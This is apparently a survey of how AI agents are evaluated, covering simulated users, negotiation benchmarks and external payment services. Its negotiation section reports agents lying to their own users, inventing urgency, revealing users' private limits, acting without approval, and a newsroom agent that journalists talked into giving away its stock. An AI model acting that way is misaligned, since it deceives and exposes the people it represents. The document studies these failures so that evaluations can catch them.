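An overall success rate can match the human one by accident. Suppose an agent succeeds with simulated customers on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and with people on 70% and 30%. If half the tasks are easy, both averages are 50%, although the simulated customers are wrong by 10 points at each level. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measure this with a calibration error, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues adapted for their index:

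- calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of w × |h − s|

Here h is the success rate with people at one level, s is the rate with simulated users, and w is the share of the human attempts made at that level.

Seshadri and colleagues tested 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, grouped by how many of five runs with a simulated user the agent had passed. They chose three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person attempted four tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so the success rates don't show how well current agents would perform.

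| Group | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

With simulated customers, the agent succeeded on 50% of these tasks. That estimate is about right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 of them spoke AAVE. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from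 other differences between the groups. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

The calibration errors are probably too high for every group, because the simulated success rates came from the same five runs used to sort the tasks by difficulty. An agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 59% chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then count as having a 0% success rate. People would appear to do better than the simulated user on such tasks even if the simulation were perfect. This bias affects comparisons between groups less, because all of them faced the same pool of tasks.

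Changing the simulated user's instructions lowered calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulated user's politeness, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and home city lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

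The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but about 24% of those with people. People caused 62% of the failures in their own conversations, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few cases in which the agent should have helped a confused customer.

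In a separate test on all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore raise its reported score by almost 9 points just by changing the model that plays the customer.

### When the simulated user breaks its instructions

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) examined role adherence separately from realism. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 telecom, airline, shop and banking tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into about six yes-or-no criteria, then checked the conversations against them. A conversation counted as faithful only if the customer met every criterion.

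| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward (%) | Faithful conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 |

The reward, the benchmark's own score for the agent, varied by 15.2 points when only the model playing the customer changed. Each model played the customer once per task, so chance explains some of the differences between neighbouring rows, but probably not the whole range.

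The agent could earn a high reward even when the simulated customer didn't follow its instructions. It scored higher with Qwen3.6-35B as the customer than with Gemma-31B, although Qwen broke its instructions far more often. Across all the models, the customer broke its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

The most common breach was early disclosure. For example, one simulated customer opened a conversation with its name and phone number, although it was instructed to wait until the agent asked for them. Early disclosure lowered the agent's pass rate by only 4.3 points on average, but in the typical comparison the pass rate was slightly higher with early disclosure than without it. Customers who strayed from their goal were less common but lowered the pass rate by 51.5 points.

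Early disclosure has little effect on the reward because the benchmark mainly checks how the task ends. If the customer volunteers a phone number, the agent skips a question, opens the account and makes the same repair as an agent that had to ask. In successful conversations, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call per conversation and one question in every four conversations. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for the number anyway, so early disclosure made no difference to its score. An agent that tends to forget such questions could pass tasks that it would fail if the customer waited to be asked.

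The same problem could affect training, because reinforcement learning with a talkative simulated customer would reward conversations in which the agent never had to gather information. Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to test this.

The figures for faithful conversations may be too high. In the telecom tasks, a program checked whether customers had performed the required actions on their simulated phones and found 54 conversations with a missing action. In 23 of those, Claude Opus 4.8 had judged that the customer met every criterion. In one successful conversation, a customer reported turning off airplane mode without doing so.

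A simulated customer that followed its role perfectly would still be unrealistic. The instructions required every customer to withhold information until the agent asked for it, but many real customers give their order number in the first line.

### Ten planted faults

Developers need some way to detect bad simulated users, and the usual metrics may miss important failures. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the metrics by creating bad simulated users on purpose. The researchers, from UCLA and the evaluation company Arena, started with recorded sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games, designs and similar projects. They wrote a profile of each person and had GPT-5.6 Terra play that person with a new agent. Then they repeated the sessions with one of ten faults added:

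| Fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical of good work because the original agent had disappointed the real user |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Early stop | Ends before it has inspected and corrected the work |
| Front-loading | States requirements at the start that would have come up later |
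| Changed goal | Asks for something other than what the real user wanted |
| Dropped constraints | Forgets firm requirements |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses the agent's problems and suggests fixes |
| Changed language | Switches language after the first message |

A good metric should score the faulty sessions lower than the original ones. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues counted a fault as caught if at least one metric in a set reliably did this. The metrics from SWE-Together caught six of the ten faults, as did those from SimulatorArena, an earlier benchmark of simulated users. The metrics from VISTA, a toolkit for building simulated users, caught five.

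None of the three sets of metrics detected favouritism. A biased simulated user can write natural messages and pursue the right goal while still changing which agent ranks higher. When the researchers combined each set's metrics into a single score, simulated users that approved broken work even scored better than those that didn't.

Similar problems occurred without any planted fault. A real user had asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. In the simulated sessions, one agent delivered the image files and another delivered only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". The real user had chosen to make videos about alternate history, but in another session the simulated user chose internet mysteries and had the agent design the whole channel around them. The relevant metrics from VISTA and SWE-Together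 gave that session full marks for keeping to the user's goal.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed their own metrics, which detected all ten faults. These metrics compare the ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions, compare the behaviour of simulated and real users as groups, and compare each simulated user with the person it represents. The last two comparisons are both needed because a group can have a realistic mix of messages while individual users pursue the wrong goals.

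Catching all ten is less impressive because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the metrics. It is also easier to detect that faulty sessions score lower on average than to identify which sessions are faulty. In a test on faults that affect individual users, the researchers set a threshold that kept 5% of the faulty sessions. At that threshold, their best metric kept only 10% of the sessions with no planted fault.

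They also applied the metrics to six simulated users on 351 real sessions:

| Simulated user | Ranking agreement | Similarity as a group | Fidelity to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-Bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
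| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No method led on all three measures. SimulatorArena's method ranked agents best, but the profile-based user with Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users more closely, both as a group and individually. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine agents tested, SimulatorArena's method put about 30 in the same order as real users' reactions did, and the Claude Sonnet 5 user put about 26. With so few agents, a difference of four pairs is weak evidence that one method ranks better in general.

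### Replaying a developer's session with another agent

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) models the reasons behind a developer's messages in a recorded coding session, so that a simulated user can react to an agent that behaves differently from the original. It extracts each thing the developer wanted, what would satisfy it, and what prompted the request. For example, if the developer objected because the agent committed its changes too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same. After each turn, the simulated user judges the agent's work against these records, updates the list of open requests, and replies in the developer's style.

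To test whether these reactions were sensible, the researchers identified actions that each real developer had objected to. They told one copy of an agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them, then replayed 89 sessions with both. With a good simulated user, the second copy should score higher. The score is the share of goals met times (r + 1) ÷ (s + 1), where r and s are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. For example, an agent scores 40% if it meets 60% of the goals and the simulated user sends eight messages where the real developer sent five.

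The copy that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons. With SWE-Together's simulated user it won 55.6%, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. When an agent departed from the recording, this simulated user often had no suitable message and let the agent carry on.

Kim and colleagues then ranked five models on 58 tasks, with one attempt at each. They also ranked the models separately by how much detail the developer gave in the opening request, and by whether the developer made reactive requests, which are raised only when something happens during the session, such as a failing test. The last column shows Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions.

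| Model | Score, all tasks | Rank, all tasks | No reactive requests | Reactive requests | Detailed opening | Brief opening | Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

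GPT-6 Sol came first when developers made no reactive requests and fourth when they did. It also came first after detailed opening requests, while Claude Opus 5.5 came first after brief ones. If these differences are real, a developer who plans everything in advance should choose a different model from one who starts with a short request and responds to the results. But each group has only 23 to 35 tasks, so a few lucky attempts could change the order.

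The overall ranking put nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order as Agent Arena's, differing only on the bottom two. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only five models.

Sixteen users of coding agents also replayed their own sessions with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking of the agents. The study did not check whether the new rankings were better. Checking this would require the same people to work with those agents on real tasks.

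This method cannot reproduce some kinds of behaviour. The simulated developer only makes requests that are in the recording, and it accepts any result the real developer did not complain about. The real developer may have been unhappy but kept quiet, or fixed the problem themselves.

### Useful comparisons and the human check

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many agents. If a simulated user raises every agent's measured success rate by 10 points, the ranking of the agents is still correct. The ranking can be wrong only if the simulated user helps some agents more than others, just as an executor can favour one skill generator over another.

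The choice of simulated user can inflate scores while leaving the ranking of models fairly stable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, compares four models on τ²-Bench with three simulated users. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated user and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. All four models scored highest with Claude Sonnet 5 in every domain, but their order on the telecom tasks was the same with all three simulated users.

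Some studies compare how simulated users and people rank models in ordinary conversation, where the agent has no tools to call. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models manage a user's emotions, reports rank correlations with human judges of 0.82 and 0.70 for two simulated users, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each simulated user gave a higher score to the model it was running on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 also dropped several places when people judged. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, simulated users that held their own conversations ranked four approaches in the same order as people did. However, they predicted an individual's preferences less accurately than that person's earlier choices did. These results support using simulated users to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to decide between close competitors.

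Simulated users can also return to an earlier moment in a conversation and act differently, which people can't do. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save the full state of a conversation, return to a turning point and send the agent a different reply. With 12 conversations per task, they found 13.6 failures per 100,000 agent-written tokens when every conversation started from the beginning, and 16.2 when four of the 12 branched from saved points. The simulated user does not have to be typical to find useful failures, because a failure is worth fixing if a real customer could plausibly trigger it. Somebody still has to read the failures, since a model judge found that about a quarter of the new replies in the airline tasks did not fit the customer's purpose.

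Developers should write down what information a simulated user has, what it may reveal and how it is likely to fail, then check its conversations against that list before relying on it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) sets out such requirements and warns that meeting them does not make a simulated user equivalent to a real one.

Claims about real users also need tests with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The developer should report whether the ranking and main conclusions held with people, and describe who took part. The developer should also keep the conversations used to improve the simulated user separate from those used to test it. For the shop, the participants should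 resemble its customers in language, age and experience.

The human test also has to include more than one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and *Lost in Simulation* each tested only one agent with people, so they measured errors in success rates but could not show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Kantharuban and Mueller say this is also an open question for their method.

The closer the agents' success rates are, the more people the shop needs to tell them apart. If agent P succeeds with 70% of customers and agent Q with 55%, the shop needs about 160 independent conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Q succeeds with 65%, the shop needs almost 1,400 with each.

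## Negotiation: when the parties want different things

The customer whose kettle arrived 34 days ago wants her money back, and the shop allows refunds for only 30 days. A clarifying question won't settle this, because the agent already knows what she wants. She and the shop have to find terms that both accept or go without an agreement. Whether the agent handles this well depends on whom it works for.

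### Four kinds of negotiation

| Negotiation | Example | Whom the agent serves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope of work | The shop owner wants 400 refund requests cleared by tonight. The agent can check only 150 properly, so they agree to start with the oldest. | The user, here the shop owner |
| Refusing a request or offering an alternative | The customer asks for a refund after the deadline. The agent declines and offers store credit. | The shop |
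| Mediating between a user and an organisation | The customer blames a fault and the shop blames her. An online marketplace's agent hears both and proposes half the money back. | Both sides, under the marketplace's rules |
| Bargaining with a third party | The customer's own assistant asks the shop for a refund. | The customer |

Whether a message is good work can depend on the agent's role. If a customer would settle for 25 dollars, her assistant should keep that from the shop, whose agent would benefit from knowing it.

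Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that SkillGenBench under-represents agents that negotiate with users. They were describing the top two rows of the table, whereas most negotiation benchmarks test the bottom row. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, points out that τ-bench and τ²-Bench put the agent on the company's side, so they cover refusals. But an agent can pass a refusal task by doing nothing, as Zhu and colleagues found, and it gets no extra credit for finding the customer a useful alternative.

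A company's agent also has to keep refusing when people pressure it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. A test that counted agreements would have given that agent a high score.

There is less evidence on mediation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. But people placing a joint order want much the same thing, so we can infer little from this about how one agent would handle a dispute between a customer and a shop.

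### Surplus and how the parties divide it

A reservation price is the worst price a party will accept. Suppose a seller will take 60 dollars or more for a used coffee machine, and a buyer will pay at most 100. The surplus is the gap between these two limits, 40 dollars, and the price determines how the parties divide it:

- buyer's gain = 100 − price
- seller's gain = price − 60
- buyer's share of the surplus = buyer's gain ÷ 40

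The buyer gains 39 dollars, or 97.5% of the surplus, at a price of 61 dollars, but only 1 dollar, or 2.5%, at 99 dollars. A verifier that checks only whether the parties reached a deal passes both outcomes, even though an agent that paid 99 dollars did almost nothing for the buyer.

If the buyer's limit were 50 dollars, no price would suit both sides, so the agent should walk away. The same verifier would wrongly fail it for doing so.

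### What a program can check

A program can confirm that both sides accepted the same terms and that the price is within the buyer's budget. If the test author specifies both reservation prices, the program can also calculate the surplus and each side's share.

A deterministic verifier can't check preferences that nobody wrote down, such as a buyer's willingness to pay 5 dollars more to a seller who delivers. A log can show that the buyer approved the deal, but not whether she understood it. A program can calculate that a price of 80 splits the surplus equally, but people may disagree about whether an equal split is fair when the seller badly needs the money. The buyer may also regret the purchase a day later, after the test has ended.

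*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested how well profit matches people's judgement of a deal. The researchers asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations between models and pick the better one. They then measured how well each score separated the preferred negotiations from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The buyer's profit scored 0.68. Combining profit with how far the buyer moved the seller's opening price and how closely the goods matched what the buyer wanted raised this to 0.80. The researchers had fitted the combined measure's weights to people's choices, which gave it an advantage over profit.

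### Deals that cost time or money

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of agents in a simulated supply chain, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and the buyer knew more about customer demand. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a game-theory solution in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs correctly as offers arrive.

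The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, not counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

In the experiment, the surplus shrinks every round. If a surplus of $40 shrank by 10% a round, a deal in the third round would be worth $32.40. Under Liang and Xu's settings, delay cost 21% to 34% of the largest possible surplus. They treat this as a stress test rather than an estimate of the real cost of waiting. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a real company might lose much less.

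The loss-making contracts are more worrying. The weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A check that only tests whether a deal was made would pass all of these contracts, even though a simple profit calculation before signing would catch them.

The division of the surplus also varied by provider. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models from two providers negotiated with each other, swapping their roles changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. A shop's results therefore depend on the supplier's model as well as its own agent's.

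### Fixing the other side

When models play both sides of a negotiation, a poor deal may be due to a tough opponent or a weak agent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion with TERMS-Bench, which uses a program as the opponent. The tester knows the program's reservation price, urgency and bargaining style, but the agent has to infer them. Each of 13 models took part in the same 1,800 price negotiations. As in fixed downstream execution, only the agent varies.

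Zhang and colleagues separate negotiations where a deal is possible from those where it is not. An agreement in the second group is an error. For the first group, they break the result down as follows:

- average share of surplus = agreement rate × average share when there is an agreement

Suppose agent A always reaches a deal and wins 40% of the surplus, while agent B reaches a deal 80% of the time and wins 60% of the surplus when it does. Agent A has the higher deal rate, but B wins more of the surplus on average, 48% compared with 40%.

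The leading models reached nearly the highest possible deal rate, but they differed in how much surplus they won, how well they judged the other side's limits and how often they broke the rules of the negotiation. A ranking by deal rate would have hidden these differences.

TERMS-Bench can also help explain a poor result. Zhang and colleagues repeat a negotiation after giving the agent accurate probabilities for the other side's hidden characteristics, and again after revealing the characteristics themselves. If a buyer's agent knows that the seller would accept 60 dollars and still pays 95, it needs to get better at using the seller's limit rather than guessing it. A scripted seller may still behave differently from a real one, just as simulated users behave differently from real users.

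### Permission and privacy

An agent can also get a good price by doing something its user did not allow. Suppose the customer tells her assistant to accept any refund of $35 or more, to ask her about offers from $25 to $35, and never to accept less than $25. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench gives each agent limits like these, along with private facts and documents that it may share only with permission.

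The benchmark has 252 situations, including refund disputes, hospital bills and private sales. Each agent faces seven versions of each situation, in which the other side may cooperate, make very low offers, invent deadlines or hide instructions in its messages. A program plays the user and approves or refuses requests according to written rules. In 30% of the situations, it also tightens the limit partway through. A verifier can therefore check consent here, but only because the test author decided in advance what the user would approve.

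An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome and does not go below the user's limit, act without a required approval or reveal private information. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based agent managed 92%, so the tasks were feasible. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one of these restrictions. When the user had tightened the limit, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

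Many agents revealed the user's limit. In one negotiation over a broadband bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that the user would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145. The company settled at $145.

Liu measured the effect of such a sentence by adding one to the rule-based agent's messages. The agent's gain fell from 70% of the best achievable surplus to zero. This is the worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploits a disclosed limit, while current models often don't.

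Deal rate still ranked the models in much the same order as the stricter measure (rank correlation 0.90), so it might help a developer choose a model. But a user can't take a completed deal as evidence that the agent kept their secrets. Liu tested no frontier models, and the models had little or no extended reasoning, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

### Agreements that have to be carried out

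A contract that satisfies both sides can still fail if nobody can deliver what it promises. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that bargain over tariffs and shares of trade. After two countries sign, a program rejects impossible terms and calculates how much each exporter can supply. If an exporter has promised 100 tonnes to each of two partners but can produce only 150, each partner may receive 75.

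Each country gets a score that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and critical supplies. An agent with ordinary step-by-step prompting reached agreement 75% of the time and had a final score of 57.1 out of 100. TACTIC, an agent that Kong and colleagues designed to learn from the results of earlier agreements, scored 68.8. (The agreement rate and the score measure different things, so the gap between 75 and 57.1 has no meaning by itself.)

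The economy is invented, and its designers chose how to weight each part of the score. The approach would still work for simpler deals. For example, a test of the refund agent could check both whether the shop agreed to pay and whether the customer received her money.

### When the user stays involved

Many negotiation benchmarks give the agent a written description of what the user wants and no further contact with the user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared this setup with negotiations in which a simulated user advises the agent, answers its questions and has to approve the final deal. They tested eight models in seven bargaining games, running each model 100 times per game in each condition. Only one side had a user, and the researchers used a model to check the transcripts for misbehaviour.

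| The user's involvement | Change in payout (%) | Runs with misbehaviour towards the user (%) | Runs with misbehaviour towards the other side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6 |
| Replies only with a neutral message | −0.3 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Advises at the start, then neutral | +7.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7 | 14.3 | 5.5 |

Agents with an active user opened with more ambitious offers on average and made smaller concessions, and their payouts rose in five of the seven games. A gain for one side isn't necessarily a gain overall. In a game where two players split 100 dollars, any extra money for the user comes from the other player, and Pan and colleagues did not report what happens when both sides have users.

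The misbehaviour included false reports and invented urgency. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Agents also turned flexible wishes into fixed demands in 17.4% of runs with a user, compared with 2.9% without. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

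Misbehaviour was almost uncorrelated with payout, so a verifier that checked only the final deal would miss it. Longer conversations explain about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side.

Some of these results need careful interpretation. An agent can't mislead a user who isn't there, so any misbehaviour towards the user counts as an increase. Besides adding a user, the experiment changed how the agent learned the preferences, which it had to ask for instead of reading in its instructions. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in 50% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%, so a shop would need to test the model it plans to use.

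### Trials with real people and goods

In all these experiments, researchers or models wrote the preferences. Anthropic has run two trials in which agents traded its employees' belongings.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack channels without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards.

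Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though people exchanged goods based on only one of them. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Across these two mixed markets, Opus sold the same items for 3.64 dollars more on average than Haiku did, a large difference given that the median price was 12 dollars. A broken folding bike sold for 65 dollars when the seller's agent was Opus and 38 dollars when it was Haiku.

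People did not seem to notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but the results suggest that a satisfaction survey can miss a loss that shows up in a price comparison.

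Judging a deal by its price can also miss problems. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The deal was real and within budget, and the snowboard suited his taste. A verifier would need a record of what he owned to detect the problem, but an agent that asked for his approval would probably have discovered it.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at what agents know about the people they serve. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare the agent's ranking with the person's.

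The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but it also means the agents were often trading for the wrong book. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, and less because they traded badly.

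Both trials used volunteers from one company, and those in *Project Deal* traded with colleagues in a friendly market. Neither trial shows how agents would do against a business that tries to exploit them.

### Whether a skill benchmark can leave bargaining out

A developer of skill benchmarks could reply that bargaining is a separate ability. SkillGenBench measures how well models turn code and documents into instructions, and an agent may negotiate well because of its underlying model, regardless of what its skill contains. Adding negotiation would then make the benchmark a noisier measure of how well models write those instructions.

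When Anthropic reran the markets in *Project Swap* with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its duties to the user, and its success rate didn't change significantly. Another set of instructions reduced breaches, but the model closed far fewer deals and its success rate fell by 7 points.

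Other instructions had large effects. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with delay. These rates explained 90% of the variation that the experimental settings produced in how the agents divided the surplus. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because the rate at which gains shrink changes what each side should accept, while an aggressive tone does not.

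*TradeWar* provides evidence about something closer to a skill. TACTIC leaves the model unchanged but keeps written lessons outside it and updates them after each episode. Over 20 episodes its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that carried nothing over between episodes reached 65.2. TACTIC also stored records of past deals and profiles of opponents, so the written lessons may account for only part of the gain.

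The objection is reasonable for a skill that converts spreadsheets or calls a code library, and a benchmark limited to such skills can leave out bargaining if its developers disclose the omission. The objection is much weaker for the shop's refund skill, which has to specify who may approve an exception, what the agent can offer instead and which facts it must not reveal. A generator can omit these written procedures or get them wrong, just as it can misstate the 30-day limit. How well an agent haggles may depend mostly on the model, but the agent relies on the owner's instructions to know when to stop and ask the owner.

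A direct test would give one agent skills that several generators wrote for the same negotiations, and have it face the same opponents with each generator's skills. None of these studies did that, so it is still unknown whether the generators that write the best skills for code would also write the best ones for an agent dealing with a customer who keeps pushing after being refused.

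## External services: recorded, sandboxed and live

After the shop agrees to make an exception for the late claim, its agent still has to send the customer $40 through a payment company's system. That system is an external service, which the agent reads from or acts on but doesn't control. Most benchmarks replace such services with something more predictable, and the replacement they choose determines which failures a test can reveal.

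### Four ways to supply a service

A developer can supply the payment service in four ways:

- A mock is a small program that returns prepared answers, such as "refund accepted" for every request.
- A sandbox is a working copy with its own records. A refund changes the copy's balance but moves no real money.
- In replay, a program records the real service's responses once and returns them whenever an agent makes a matching call.
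- In a live test, the agent calls the real service.

| | Repeatability | Realism | Freedom to take a new route | Risk of real effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock | High | Low, limited to what its author thought of | Low | None |
| Sandbox | High, if the developer resets it between runs | Medium, with working rules but invented data | High | Low |
| Replay | High | Real responses, but frozen on the day of recording | Low, because unrecorded calls fail | None, except while recording |
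| Live | Low | High | High | High for payments and emails |

The shop database in τ-bench is a sandbox. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) combines recorded and live services. It records the responses of an agent's real tools, then runs the agent again with one response altered. Calls that match the recording get the recorded response, but once the agent takes a different path, its calls go to the real tools. This gives the agent more freedom than pure replay, but the live part of the run is less repeatable and can have real effects.

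### What a live service adds

A live service can behave in ways a mock rarely does. A stock level or exchange rate may change between two calls. A rate limit, which caps the number of calls per minute, can block an agent that is processing a long queue of refunds. A batch of ten refunds may stop after the fifth. Some actions can't be undone, such as an email telling the wrong customer that her refund is coming.

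Some results also arrive late. For example, a bank may reject a refund two days after the payment company accepted it, when the agent has moved on to other work. *Gaia2* (2026) simulates such delays with timed events and notifies the agent of them at the start of its next step. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests a main agent that keeps working while other agents handle parts of the job. The task may have changed by the time their results come in. All nine agents tested succeeded less often when results arrived this way than when they arrived in batches.

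### A refund that times out

Suppose the agent requests the refund, the service pays the 40 dollars, and the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. The agent sees only a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived or the service were still working on it. Looking up the refund may not reveal whether it was paid, because some services take a few minutes to show a new payment in their records.

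Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what each reaction leads to. Applied to the refund, their analysis gives the number of times the customer gets her 40 dollars:

| What the agent does after the timeout | The request was lost | The request is still in progress | The service paid, but the record is not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
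| Tries again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves the refund unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request carries the same key, the service recognises it and doesn't make the payment again. The agent therefore has to attach the key to its first request. The payment company Stripe offers these keys so that callers can safely repeat a request after a connection error, as its *Idempotent requests* explains. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* adds that a server error with the code 500 leaves the outcome unknown, so the caller should not retry with a new key until it has found out what happened.

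A retry without the key can also turn out well by luck. If the first request was lost, the customer gets exactly 40 dollars, and a verifier that checks the database passes an agent that could have paid her twice. Liu, Liu and Lu therefore score the result separately from whether the agent had good grounds for retrying.

They also found that one model's choice of key depended on the prompt's wording. Their prompts gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and, in some versions, an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", the model retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", the model did so in only 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the correct key every time.

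### When checking first is not enough

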